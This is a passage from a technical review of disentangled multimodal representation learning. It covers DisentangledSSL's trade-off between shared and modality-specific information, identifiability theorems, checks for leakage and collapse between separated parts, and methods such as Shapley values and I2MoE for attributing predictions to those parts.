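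$$I(Z;X_1) = I(Z;X_2) = I(X_1;X_2).$$

The second equality holds if $Z$ keeps everything that $X_1$ reveals about $X_2$. The first holds if $Z$ contains nothing else, because

$$I(Z;X_1) - I(Z;X_2) = I(Z;X_1\mid X_2),$$

which is the information $Z$ has about $X_1$ that $X_2$ lacks.

MNI is easy to reach when photographs of glass and wooden tables have correct captions. If $Z$ is the material, all three quantities are one bit. Suppose instead that one caption in ten names the wrong material. The photograph and caption then share only 0.53 bits. The material still captures all the shared information, but it carries one bit about the photograph, so the other 0.47 bits are specific to the photograph. An encoder could reduce this excess by sometimes outputting the wrong material, but it would also lose shared information.

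Two Gaussian variables show how large this problem can be. Variables with correlation $r$ share $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$ bits, so if $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, they share 0.74 bits. Let $Z$ be $X_1$ plus enough independent Gaussian noise that $I(Z;X_1)$ is also 0.74 bits. By the same formula, $Z$ and $X_1$ have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation between $Z$ and $X_2$ is therefore $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, which gives $I(Z;X_2) = 0.38$ bits, about half of what MNI requires. No other encoder would do better, because adding Gaussian noise is the best way to compress a Gaussian variable while preserving information about another Gaussian variable correlated with it. With less noise, $Z$ can hold 0.72 of the 0.74 shared bits, but it then holds 3 bits about $X_1$, of which 2.28 are specific to $X_1$, and keeping all the shared information would require an exact copy of $X_1$.

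*An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives some conditions that determine whether MNI is attainable. It is attainable if one modality is a function of the other, or if the data fall into groups that each modality identifies without error and the modalities are independent within each group, as with the correctly captioned tables. It is unattainable if two dependent modalities can occur in every combination, even if some combinations are rare. Real measurements are often like this. For example, in drug screening, a drug's molecular structure determines how it works, but images of the treated cells show the mechanism only partly, through effects such as cell death.

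### How DisentangledSSL handles the trade-off

Wang and colleagues' method, DisentangledSSL, lets the user choose how much shared information to give up to remove modality-specific detail. Their ideal shared part minimises $I(Z;X_1\mid X_2)$ among representations that lose at most $\delta$ bits of shared information. For the Gaussian pair, $\delta = 0$ would force the encoder to copy $X_1$.

**Step 1** trains a shared part for each modality. For the first modality it maximises

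$$I(Z_c^1;X_2) - \beta\, I(Z_c^1;X_1\mid X_2).$$

RePercENT uses the same objective for its shared parts. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of each bit of specific detail. The Gaussian pair has an exact solution:

| $\beta$ | Bits about $X_2$ (of 0.74) | Bits of specific detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 3.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 1.78 or more | 0 | 0 |

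No row gives the correct separation. At $\beta = 0.01$, the "shared" part is mostly modality-specific detail. At $\beta \geq 1.78$, the best representation is empty, even though the variables are strongly correlated.

**Step 2** freezes the shared parts and trains the specific ones. For the first modality it maximises

$$I(Z_s^1, Z_c^2;X_1) - \lambda\, I(Z_s^1;Z_c^1).$$

Here $Z_c^2$, the shared part computed from the other modality, replaces $X_2$. The penalty weighted by $\lambda$ discourages overlap between the first modality's specific part and its own shared part. RePercENT trains its unique parts in almost the same way, but it penalises overlap with the other modality's shared part instead. If $\lambda$ is too low, the specific part may repeat shared information, and if it is too high, the specific part may lose modality-specific information.

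The shared parts are trained first because their objective does not involve the specific parts. Joint training would also let the encoders reduce the overlap penalty by removing information from the shared part. Freezing the shared part prevents this.

Wang and colleagues prove four propositions about the two steps:

- If MNI is attainable, step 1 reaches it for every positive $\beta$.
- If it is not, and each extra bit about $X_1$ brings less and less about $X_2$, every $\beta$ corresponds to one tolerance $\delta$. Raising $\beta$ lowers the shared part's information about both modalities.
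- If MNI is attainable, replacing $X_2$ with $Z_c^2$ in step 2 does not change which specific part is best.
- If it is not, the replacement changes the first term of step 2 by at most $\delta$ bits.

These guarantees apply to exact optima, but a real network works with estimates. Like RePercENT, DisentangledSSL estimates the reward in step 1 with InfoNCE and replaces the penalty with the KL bound. For the distributions Wang and colleagues chose, this bound becomes a reward for similarity between the two shared vectors. So in practice $\beta$ is an extra weight on pulling matching pairs together, and its values can't be compared with those in the Gaussian table. Step 2 uses an orthogonality loss as its overlap penalty and, like FactorCL without labels, relies on altered copies of the inputs.

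### What happened in the experiments

Wang and colleagues first generated data from known shared and modality-specific variables, adding noise so that MNI was unattainable. At low $\beta$, simple classifiers could predict both shared and modality-specific labels from the shared representation. As $\beta$ rose, accuracy fell for both kinds of label, as the theory predicts. With less noise, the shared representation contained less information specific to one modality at the same $\beta$. At very high $\beta$, nearly all inputs had the same representation, and the autoencoder DMVAE did better.

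In a variant of this simulation, both modalities contained exact copies of 15 shared variables, while another 35 shared variables were entangled with specific variables and noise. The encoder's first layer gave the exact copies about 20 times as much weight as the other inputs at low $\beta$ and nearly 80 times as much at higher values. The ratio fell to 1 when the representation collapsed. A higher $\beta$ thus makes the encoder rely more on information that it can extract without specific detail, until the representation collapses.

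The real data came from MultiBench, a collection of multimodal prediction tasks. The MIMIC task is to predict from hospital records whether a patient has a diagnosis from a certain group. The other four tasks use video and text to predict sentiment (MOSEI and MOSI), humour (UR-FUNNY) and sarcasm (MUSTARD). Wang and colleagues trained the model without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to each part of its representation. They compared the results with those of CLIP, which is trained only to capture shared information.

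| Task | CLIP | Shared part | Specific part | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 64.97% | 63.16% | 65.73% | 66.44% |
| MOSEI | 76.87% | 76.94% | 75.99% | 77.45% |
| MOSI | 64.24% | 65.16% | 51.70% | 65.11% |
| UR-FUNNY | 62.73% | 64.14% | 60.27% | 64.24% |
| MUSTARD | 56.04% | 54.11% | 61.60% | 56.52% |

The shared part predicted the label on MOSI, where the specific part was barely better than guessing, and the reverse was true on MUSTARD. Wang and colleagues suggest that sarcasm depends on cues such as an ironic tone or a sardonic expression, which may appear in only one modality. The scores do not show which modality supplied these cues, because they do not separate the video's specific part from the text's.

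DisentangledSSL's lead over CLIP on MUSTARD, 61.60% against 56.04%, is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues report the best of three results for their method, while CLIP has only one representation. The 61.60% comes from the modality-specific part alone. With the shared and specific parts together, DisentangledSSL scores 56.52%, less than half a point ahead of CLIP. Since the combined representation includes the specific part, the drop probably reflects overfitting on a data set of just 690 videos. The scores also varied by several points between training runs. On the other tasks the lead over CLIP is between 0.6 and 1.5 points, and DisentangledSSL scored lower on MOSEI and UR-FUNNY in Rizou and colleagues' comparison.

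The pattern on MOSI is more convincing because JointOpt, which trains all the parts at once, shows it too. JointOpt scored 65.02% with its shared part and 53.89% with its specific part. But FOCAL scored 62.10% and 61.61%, so someone who used only FOCAL would have concluded that both kinds of information predict sentiment about equally well.

Drug screening tests more directly whether $\beta$ is useful. The task is to find the molecule that produced a given change in cells, using only the shared parts. On cell images, the correct molecule was among the top ten in 13.12% of cases with a tuned $\beta$, 11.53% with $\beta = 0$ and 11.59% with CLIP. On gene activity, tuning raised the rate by less, from 15.81% to 16.39%. Reconstruction gain, a measure introduced in the same experiments, compares how well an input can be rebuilt from the parts together and separately.

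### What no method can recover from one modality

The propositions about DisentangledSSL concern how much information a representation contains. Explaining a prediction also requires knowing what the information is about, and a representation can have the right number of bits while mixing several properties. Identifiability is the question of whether the data determine the underlying factors, given unlimited examples and perfect training.

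Without labels or further assumptions, data from a single modality do not determine the underlying factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that any set of two or more independent continuous factors has infinitely many alternatives with exactly the same distribution, in which every variable depends on all the original factors.

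Suppose the brightness of the table, $a$, and the brightness of the wall, $b$, are independent standard Gaussian variables. Then $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ are too. A decoder that first recovers $a$ and $b$ from this second pair generates the same photographs as one that starts from $a$ and $b$. We therefore cannot tell from any number of photographs which pair is the real one, and an independence penalty cannot help because both pairs are independent.

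The theorem does not rule out that real data have structure a suitable model can exploit. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, seven image data sets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. Method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. They also found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. Settings that had worked on another data set under another measure did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time.

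### What pairs of inputs can recover

A second modality removes some of this ambiguity. If the captions describe the table's brightness but not the wall's, an encoder can match photographs to captions using $a$, but only approximately using $(a+b)/\sqrt2$.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turned this idea into a theorem for pairs of images. They call factors that stay the same within a pair content, $c$, and factors that may change style, $s$. Their goal is block-identifiability, which means that the learned representation $\hat c$ satisfies

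$$\hat c = h(c)$$

for some invertible function $h$. Such a representation contains all the information about the content and nothing else, but it may mix the content factors with each other. If the table's brightness and its height are both content, the theorem separates the two of them from the wall without separating them from each other.

To reach this goal, training must pull the representations of each pair together while keeping their entropy as high as possible. A representation that depended on style would sometimes give the two members of a pair different vectors, and one that dropped some of the content would have lower entropy than it could. InfoNCE approximates this objective when it compares each pair with very many mismatched pairs.

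Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extended the proof to different modalities, such as images and text. Each modality has its own process for turning factors into observations and may have factors that the other lacks. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The shared factors have exactly the same value in both modalities.
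- Each observation determines all the factors that produced it.
- The factors are continuous, and all combinations of their values can occur.
- Modality-specific factors are independent of the shared ones.
- The size of the representation equals the number of shared factors.

Under the first assumption, the Gaussian pair has no content to recover, even though the variables share 0.74 bits, because only constant functions of $X_1$ always equal a function of $X_2$. The theorem covers factors that are exactly the same in both modalities, and $\beta$ matters for everything that is only approximately shared.

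Daunhawer and colleagues tested the theorem on computer-generated images paired with text descriptions. The object's shape and position always matched across the two modalities, but its colour was only loosely shared because the text used colour names from randomly chosen palettes. Once the learned representation had more than three or four dimensions, it captured shape and position well and mostly discarded image-specific factors such as the object's rotation. With more dimensions, it also captured colour, so the size of the representation also affects what counts as shared. The wording of the text was unrelated to the image, yet it could be predicted from the representation with 48% to 80% accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to the wording varying discretely, among a few phrase types, which violates the assumption that factors are continuous.

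A shared part can also omit shared information. von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder on pairs of small crops from the same image. A classifier could then identify the background colour perfectly from the representation, but it recognised the object only 14% of the time, which is chance for seven kinds of object. When they also distorted the colours, the classifier recognised the object every time. Both crops had contained the object in the first experiment too, but the encoder could match them by colour alone. A shared part's failure to predict a label is therefore weak evidence that the modalities share no information about that label.

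### Recovering the specific parts

The results so far concern the shared block. For the rest, *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter condition. Its method can recover what remains of one block after removing its overlap with another if the remainder is independent of the overlap. If glass tables tend to stand in front of white walls, the condition fails because wall colour is correlated with the table's material. A representation of the wall then also predicts the material, and an independence penalty would remove some real information about the wall.

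Dependence between the factors also makes probes harder to interpret. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the learned representation explained at most 7% of the variation in style when all the factors were independent, and 37% when factors were correlated only within the content block and within the style block. Daunhawer and colleagues, who saw the same effect, point out that correlated content needs fewer dimensions, which leaves room for style. When style also depended on content, the figure rose to 80%. That rise doesn't necessarily mean the shared block absorbed more style, because style can then be partly predicted from content alone.

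Yao and colleagues prove that, with three or more modalities, one encoder per modality is enough to recover the shared block of every subset of modalities, and that the intersection of two recovered blocks can also be recovered. In principle, this isolates what a tissue slide shares with both the genes and the clinical record. RePercENT's pairwise parts overlap and do not isolate this information. However, the theorem assumes that sharing is exact and the factors are continuous.

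Biomedical modalities rarely record exactly the same quantity. For example, genes influence insomnia, but a night of sleep measurements does not reveal a person's genes. *Causal Representation Learning from Multi-modal Biomedical Observations* (Sun, Kong et al., 2025) therefore requires only that a modality's factors have enough influence on the other modalities. Its method can then separate these factors from information unconnected to the other modalities. This avoids the problem of inexact sharing by defining the shared block more broadly. For the Gaussian pair, the block would be all of $X_1$, including the detail that $X_2$ lacks. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) similarly counts a factor as shared if it is causally associated with factors in another modality.

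Sun and colleagues can also identify individual factors if there are so few causal links between modalities that any mixture of the true factors would need more. The relationships they found in a real data set of human health measurements agreed with earlier biomedical research, which is encouraging, but the true factors in that data set are unknown.

Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, prove that individual factors, both shared and modality-specific, can be recovered when the shared ones appear in only some modalities. They criticise earlier work for assuming a one-to-one mapping between factors and observations, since an image has far more pixels than factors. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because von Kügelgen and colleagues already allow the possible images to fill only a small part of pixel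 space. The new theorem is also demanding, because it requires every modality to have another modality with which it shares nothing. This condition fails for a slide, a gene table and a clinical record that all reflect how aggressive a tumour is.

| Assumption | How real data break it |
|---|---|
| Shared factors have exactly the same value | Wrong captions, measurement errors, a hidden object |
| An observation determines its factors | One object covers another, or two causes look alike |
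| Factors are continuous | Words, cell types and mutations are discrete |
| Specific factors are independent of shared ones | Certain wall colours go with certain tables |
| The number of shared factors is known | Users have to choose it by trial and error |
| Unlimited data and perfect training | Finite samples, and encoders that settle for easy matches |

A separation can still be useful when the theorems' assumptions fail. Daunhawer and colleagues' encoder recovered the object's shape even though shape is discrete, which breaks one of those assumptions. But the theorems then no longer guarantee what the shared and modality-specific parts contain, so researchers have to check each trained model.

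### Reporting results over several settings

When MNI is unattainable, the statement "the prediction relies on shared information" is incomplete without the value of $\beta$, or of whatever setting plays its role. Wang and colleagues' own results show that some conclusions survive a change of $\beta$ and others do not:

| Task | $\beta$ | Shared part | Specific part | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
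| MOSI | 0.0001 | 65.16% | 51.70% | 64.97% |
| MOSI | 0.01 | 65.16% | 51.70% | 65.11% |
| MOSI | 1 | 63.31% | 50.87% | 63.95% |
| MIMIC | 0.01 | 62.73% | 66.05% | 66.25% |
| MIMIC | 1 | 63.16% | 65.73% | 66.44% |
| MIMIC | 100 | 61.94% | 62.82% | 62.70% |
| MUSTARD | 0.01 | 56.28% | 58.70% | 55.80% |
| MUSTARD | 1 | 54.11% | 61.60% | 56.52% |
| MUSTARD | 100 | 57.25% | 61.84% | 57.97% |

On MOSI the shared part leads by more than 12 points at every setting. On MIMIC the specific part leads by 3.3 points at $\beta = 0.01$ but by only 0.9 at $\beta = 100$, about as much as the scores vary between runs. The accuracy of both parts together also falls at $\beta = 100$, so some useful information was lost rather than moved between the parts. On MUSTARD the specific part leads at every setting, by 2.4 to 7.5 points.

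A useful range for $\beta$ starts low enough that the shared part still contains some property known to be specific, and ends just before the representation collapses. Each setting needs several training runs, because a difference between two values of $\beta$ may come only from the random seeds. Sweeping $\beta$ can also show how closely a property is shared. If the material can still be read from the shared part at a high $\beta$, while the table's style disappears at a lower one, the material is probably more closely shared than the style.

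## Testing whether the separated parts are independent

A low separation penalty at the end of training is poor evidence that the parts are separate, because training adjusted the encoders to lower it. The five checks below use frozen encoders and examples held out from training. Cross-probing comes first because it shows which information is in which part, and repeat runs come last because they require training the whole model again.

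### 1. Cross-probing

In cross-probing, a researcher trains a separate probe to predict each known factor from each part. Each part should predict its own factors and do no better than chance on the others. For the photographs of glass and wooden tables, the shared part should predict the material but score only 50% on the wall colour, and the photo-specific part should do the reverse.

Sanchez and colleagues ran this check on pairs of computer-generated scenes that shared an object shape but varied in colour. In an earlier image-translation model, a probe could read the floor colour from the shared part with 99.9% accuracy, where chance was 10%, and the shape from the exclusive part with almost 100% accuracy, where chance was 25%. Each part therefore contained information that belonged in the other. The exclusive part still controlled the colours of the images the model generated, so someone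 judging the separation only by those images would have thought it had worked.

Probing both parts together gives further information. Vo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise the digit in pairs of handwritten digits and house numbers. Their results for the handwritten digits include DCMEM, a two-modality model with a contrastive loss:

| Model | Shared part | Private part | Both parts |
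|---|---|---|---|
| DMVAE | 86.2% | 67.3% | 97.0% |
| MMVAE+ | 85.7% | 47.1% | 95.3% |
| Hölder++ | 97.0% | 38.7% | 97.7% |
| DCMEM | 98.9% | 24.1% | 98.9% |

The private part should score 10% if it contains no information about the digit, but no model achieves this. In DMVAE, adding the private part to the shared part raises accuracy by almost 11 points, so the private part contains information about the digit that the classifier could not get from the shared part. In DCMEM, adding it does not raise accuracy, which suggests that the private part duplicates some of the information in the shared part. For the house numbers, the private parts of all these models scored between 11% and 13%.

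Vo and colleagues also kept the private part fixed, drew the shared part at random and classified the generated images. For DMVAE, the predicted digit matched the original only 16.8% of the time, averaged over generation within and across the two kinds of image. The decoder evidently used little of the digit information that a probe could read from the private part. A classifier trained on the parts might use much more of it, so a test on generated images cannot replace the probe.

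A probe that scores at chance does not prove that the information is gone, because another classifier may still recover it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to hide a demographic attribute from an adversary, a classifier trained alongside it to predict that attribute. After 50 rounds of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about chance. They then trained a new classifier with the same architecture and data on the finished representation, and it reached 56.0%, so the encoder had only learned to hide the attribute from the original adversary. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a plain logistic regression still recovered considerable information after adversarial training.

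The measured leak also depends on the type of probe. In Sanchez and colleagues' handwriting experiment, a small neural network identified the writer from the exclusive part 10.8% of the time, where the ideal was about 2%. A much simpler method, which copies the label of the most similar example, succeeded 19.7% of the time, so testing with the network alone would have underestimated the leak by almost half. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives theoretical conditions under which an adversarial probe is exactly as accurate on a representation that still contains the unwanted features as on one without them. This can happen when the unwanted attribute coincides with the task label in the examples closest to the decision boundary.

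The best approach is to train several kinds of new probe and report the most accurate one. The same probes should be run on the encoder's output before it is split. If they cannot predict the factor from that output either, their failure on one part is only weak evidence that the part lacks the factor. Even if the parts pass every test, the result covers only labelled factors.

Retrieval can test for leakage without labels. In *Disentangled Noisy Correspondence Learning*, Dang, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a model, DisNCL, on pairs of photographs and captions, 20% of them deliberately mismatched. They then tried to find each photograph's caption using only the modality-specific parts, which should fail if those parts share no information. Retrieval was close to random guessing. It worked well in a version without the separation losses, so the test can detect at least some leaks.

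Near-chance retrieval does not rule out two kinds of leak. If the photo-specific part contains the material but the caption-specific part does not, retrieval has nothing to match. If both contain it but encode it in different coordinates, directly comparing the vectors can miss it. Training a new matching network to retrieve captions' shared parts from photo-specific parts would test for both kinds of leak.

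### 2. A measure of dependence between the parts

A dependence measure compares the parts directly, so it can pick up leaks in properties that nobody has labelled. But a linear measure misses the same nonlinear dependence as a covariance penalty. Suppose the shared factor $c$ is a standard normal variable and the specific part stores $p = c^2$. Then

$$\text{Cov}(c, p) = \mathbb{E}[c^3] - \mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[c^2] = 0 - 0 \cdot 1 = 0.$$

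The correlation is zero, so a linear check passes, even though $c$ fully determines $p$ and $p$ determines $c$ except for its sign.

Some probes also miss the dependence in this example. A linear regression cannot predict $c$ from $p$ any better than always guessing zero. Even the most flexible probe will score 50% if the label is whether $c$ is positive, but a suitable probe will always be right if the label is whether $c$ lies between −1 and 1.

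Distance correlation detects the dependence between $c$ and $c^2$, with a value of about 0.54 given unlimited data. The value is below 1 because distance correlation reaches 1 only if one part is a shifted, rotated or rescaled copy of the other. A value of about 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the parts are half independent.

Eijpe, Lakbir and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the gap between Performance and Interpretability*, show the same gap between linear and nonlinear checks in a real model. Their model, DIMAFx, predicts cancer survival from tissue slides and gene activity. Its separation loss penalises distance correlation. They compared DIMAFx with a variant without this loss and with PIBD, an earlier survival model that also separates its parts. The orthogonality score is the absolute cosine similarity between the parts. Lower is better for both measures, and the figures are averages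 over four cancer types.

| Model | Orthogonality score | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PIBD | 0.273 | 0.682 |
| DIMAFx without separation loss | 0.058 | 0.766 |
| DIMAFx | 0.058 | 0.471 |

The separation loss does not improve the orthogonality score, but it makes a large difference to distance correlation. PIBD scores much worse than DIMAFx without the loss on orthogonality, but better on distance correlation. Eijpe and colleagues conclude that DIMAFx's architecture already separates the parts linearly, but that nonlinear separation requires the loss.

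The remaining distance correlation of 0.471 is hard to interpret. Eijpe and colleagues acknowledge that the parts are not completely independent, but some of the correlation may come from small samples, which inflate this measure. It was lowest for breast cancer (0.333), which had the most samples, and rose steadily as the data sets shrank, up to 0.615 for kidney cancer. To estimate this effect, one could repeatedly match each patient's shared part with another patient's specific part and recalculate the correlation. Only the excess over these shuffled values is evidence of dependence. A second measure that training did not target, such as HSIC, would also make the result more convincing.

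Mutual information would be the ideal measure, but researchers have to estimate it with another neural network. Dang and colleagues' estimate fell by about 90% when they added the separation losses. This is encouraging, but a low estimate can also mean that the estimating network failed to find the dependence.

They also present a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map designed to keep similar vectors close together. The shared, photo-specific and caption-specific vectors form three distinct clusters in DisNCL and mix in the version without separation losses. This is weak evidence that the parts are independent. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could have come from data with strongly separated clusters or from data with arbitrarily weakly separated ones. More importantly, whether the parts form distinct clusters doesn't show whether they are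 independent. If the specific part were an exact copy of the shared part with 100 added to every coordinate, the plot would show two clear clusters, while independent parts with the same distribution would mix.

Even a perfect score on a good dependence measure does not show that each part contains the right information. If the contents were swapped, so that the "shared" part held the wall colour and the "specific" part held the material, the two parts would still be completely independent, and only cross-probing would reveal the mistake.

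### 3. Reconstruction gain

Wang and colleagues calculate reconstruction gain by training small decoders on the shared part, the specific part and the two together. They score each decoder by $R^2$, the proportion of the input's variation that it reproduces on new data. The gain is the improvement in $R^2$ when a decoder gets both parts instead of one.

Suppose the material and the wall each account for half of the variation in the photographs. With a clean separation, each part alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.5 and both together give 1, so the gain is 0.5. If the specific part also contains the material, it gives an $R^2$ of 1 by itself, and the shared part adds nothing.

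Wang and colleagues measured the gain on their two drug-screening data sets, which pair molecules with either cell images or gene activity.

| Method | Molecule, image data | Cell images | Molecule, gene data | Gene activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 0.117 | 0.547 | 0.122 | 0.618 |
| DMVAE | 0.123 | 0.545 | 0.139 | 0.605 |
| JointOpt | 0.130 | 0.524 | 0.103 | 0.604 |
| DisentangledSSL | 0.153 | 0.591 | 0.143 | 0.622 |

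DisentangledSSL has the highest gain in every column, though its lead is clear only on the image data. A high gain shows that the parts complement each other, but there can still be a good deal of leakage, because the specific part can hold a copy of some shared information and leave plenty for the shared part to add. On gene activity, FOCAL's gain is only 0.004 lower than DisentangledSSL's, yet in Wang and colleagues' simulations, a probe could predict the shared label from FOCAL's specific parts with high accuracy.

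A low gain is also ambiguous. The gains for molecules are all below 0.16, which could mean that the parts overlap heavily or that even both parts together reconstruct the molecule badly. Reporting each gain with the three $R^2$ values behind it would distinguish these cases.

Exchanging parts between examples is a useful follow-up. Wang and colleagues combined the shared part of one drug's molecule with the specific part of cells treated with other drugs, then generated the cells' response. If the specific part also contains the other drugs' effects, the generated response will shift towards those effects. On the image data, using the correct molecule brought the generated responses closer to the expected ones by 20.9 units with DisentangledSSL, but only 15.3 with FOCAL.

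### 4. Collapse

A collapsed part passes the dependence check, and no probe can read another part's factors from it. When the shared part collapsed at very high $\beta$ in Wang and colleagues' simulation, its accuracy on modality-specific labels was about 50%. That is the ideal result, so the collapsed part falsely appeared to be well separated.

One can test whether a part is empty by checking that its vectors vary between examples and that a probe can read the factors it is meant to encode. A part can pass both checks even if the prediction doesn't use it, so Eijpe and colleagues also calculated each part's share of the total absolute Shapley values. In DIMAFx, the specific parts accounted for 24.6% and the shared parts for 75.4%, so neither kind had collapsed. Without the separation loss, the specific parts accounted for 56.9%, so the loss also changed how much the prediction relied on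 each kind.

Totals like these can hide the collapse of a single part, so each part needs a separate score. The 24.6% combines the slide-specific and gene-specific parts, and for breast cancer the gene-specific features all had low Shapley values. A large share for one part still shows only that the prediction uses that part, and the information it uses may have leaked into it.

### 5. New random seeds

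The last check is to retrain the model from different random starting points and repeat the first four checks, because results can vary widely between runs. In Vo and colleagues' comparison, a classifier read the digit from the private part for handwriting with an average accuracy of 38.9% for CMVAE, a variant of MMVAE+, and 38.7% for Hölder++. But the standard deviation over three runs was 13.5 points for CMVAE and 2.3 for Hölder++, so a single run of CMVAE could have looked much better or much worse than Hölder++.

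DCMEM was even less stable on photographs and captions of birds from eight species. When Vo and colleagues grouped the photographs by their shared parts, the groups matched the species with an average accuracy of 34.4%. The standard deviation over ten runs was 28.5 points, so the average is a poor guide to any one run. DCMEM had been the best of the compared models at separating handwritten digits from their style, so a model that separates the parts well on one data set may not do so on another.

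Consistent results across runs show that the separation doesn't depend on a lucky initialization, but it can still be poor, because every run can have the same leak. For example, DMVAE's private part for handwriting had an average digit accuracy of 67.3%, with a standard deviation of only 4.3 points. Someone explaining the predictions of a particular trained model also needs that model to pass, whatever the average is.

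### Reading a table of results

The following probe accuracies are invented. They are for a model trained on photographs of tables and their captions, and tested on 1,000 new pairs. Each caption is formal or casual, regardless of what its photograph shows. Each factor has two equally common values, so chance accuracy is 50%.

| Part (invented results) | Material | Wall colour | Formal or casual |
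|---|---|---|---|
| Photo, shared | 97% | 58% | 50% |
| Photo, specific | 74% | 95% | 51% |
| Photo, both parts | 97% | 96% | 50% |
| Caption, shared | 98% | 50% | 71% |
| Caption, specific | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Caption, both parts | 98% | 50% | 71% |

With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error near 50% is about 1.6 points, so scores of 51% and 52% are compatible with chance. The 58% score is not, so the photo's shared part contains a little information about the wall colour.

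The leak in the other direction is more serious. A probe can read the material from the photo-specific part with 74% accuracy, so a prediction that relies on this part may be using the material rather than the wall. Both parts together predict the material no better than the shared part alone, which suggests that the photo-specific part holds an imperfect copy of the same information.

The caption-specific part has probably collapsed, unless it holds something without a label, such as the caption's length. It looks perfectly separated in the first two columns, but the third shows that it doesn't contain its own factor, style, either. Some of the information about style is in the caption's shared part instead, and the rest seems to be lost, since both parts together reach only 71%.

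A stronger separation penalty might remove the copy of the material from the photo-specific part. It would not restore information to the caption-specific part, and it could also strip the photo-specific part of its information, so it is important to check whether the 95% for wall colour holds after retraining.

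## Tracing a prediction to the separated parts

Once a researcher knows what each part contains, the next step is to measure how much each contributes to a prediction. Some methods test what the model uses, while others only describe its structure.

### Crediting the parts

The easiest case is a linear head, which adds up the parts with fixed weights:

$$r = b + \sum_k w_k^\top z_k .$$

Part $k$ contributes $w_k^\top(z_k - \bar z_k)$ to the difference between an example's score and the average score. Suppose a model estimates a table's price as $r = 3s + p$. The shared part $s$ is 1 for glass and 0 for wood, the photo-specific part $p$ is 1 for a white wall and 0 for a blue one, and all four combinations are equally common. A glass table in front of a white wall has an estimated price of 4, which is 2 above average. The shared part contributes 1.5 of this difference and the photo-specific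 part contributes 0.5. The weights alone don't reliably show how much each part contributes, because an encoder can double a part's values while the head halves its weight, without changing any prediction.

With any kind of head, one can replace a part in the trained model and see how the score changes. The change depends on the replacement. The price score falls by 1.5 when $s$ is replaced with the average $s$, and by 3 when it is replaced with a wooden table's $s$.

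Replacing one part at a time also miscounts when the head combines parts. If the score is $s \times p$, the same table scores 1, which is 0.75 above average. Replacing either part with random draws lowers the score by 0.5 on average, so the two drops add up to 1 instead of 0.75. Shapley values over the parts avoid this by assigning 0.375 to each part, for a total of 0.75. With a linear head, they equal the contributions in the formula above.

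Good separation makes these tests more reliable. If the parts are independent, one example's shared part could naturally occur with another's specific part. The Shapley values are then the same whether we fill in missing parts at random or only with values that fit the rest.

All three methods track a part's effect on the output, so they test whether the model uses that part. If information leaks from one part into another, however, they attribute its effect to the part it leaked into.

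### Weights over interaction experts

Xin, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *I2MoE*, build the credit into the model. I2MoE is a mixture of experts, in which several sub-networks each make a prediction and another network decides how much weight each prediction gets. With two modalities there are four experts: one for the unique information in each modality, one for redundancy and one for synergy. The output is

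$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i\,\hat y_i ,$$

with new weights $w_i$ for every example.

Every expert receives both modalities. To make the experts specialise, training replaces one modality's representation with random numbers and compares each expert's output before and after:

| Expert | Photo replaced | Caption replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Photo-unique | Output should change | Output should stay the same |
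| Caption-unique | Output should stay the same | Output should change |
| Synergy | Output should change | Output should change |
| Redundancy | Output should stay the same | Output should stay the same |

These rules are looser than the names suggest. An expert that gets the table's material from the photograph alone fully satisfies the photo-unique rule, even though the caption also contains the material. An expert that only adds up evidence from both inputs can satisfy the synergy rule without any joint effect.

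The weights can also mislead, because a heavily weighted expert whose output is near zero barely affects the prediction. An expert's contribution is $w_i \hat y_i$ rather than $w_i$. For one film that I2MoE correctly labelled as animation, the synergy expert's score was negative, so any weight on that expert counted against the label. The network that sets the weights also takes both modalities as input, so a caption can change the photo-unique expert's contribution even if that expert's output doesn't depend on the caption.

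I2MoE often predicts better than the model it extends. On an Alzheimer's data set with 2,380 samples and four modalities, adding the experts to a multimodal transformer raised accuracy from 59.6% to 65.1%. With the experts but without the training rules, accuracy was 58.7%, so the gain does not come from the extra parameters alone. Performance also rose on three of the other four data sets, but accuracy on hospital records fell from 72.4% to 69.8%.

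The evidence for the explanations is weaker. Xin and colleagues showed the expert weights for 20 films to 15 people, who rated the weights as mostly or completely making sense 70.4% of the time. These ratings measure plausibility, because someone looking at a poster and a plot summary can judge which should be useful but can't tell which one the model used.

I2MoE compresses each modality into a single vector before passing it to the experts, so it cannot show which word interacts with which part of an image. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) introduces FL-I2MoE, which keeps the separate vectors for words and image patches. The model first finds the features that matter most to each expert, then scores pairs of features from different modalities by switching them on and off.

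For synergy, it averages

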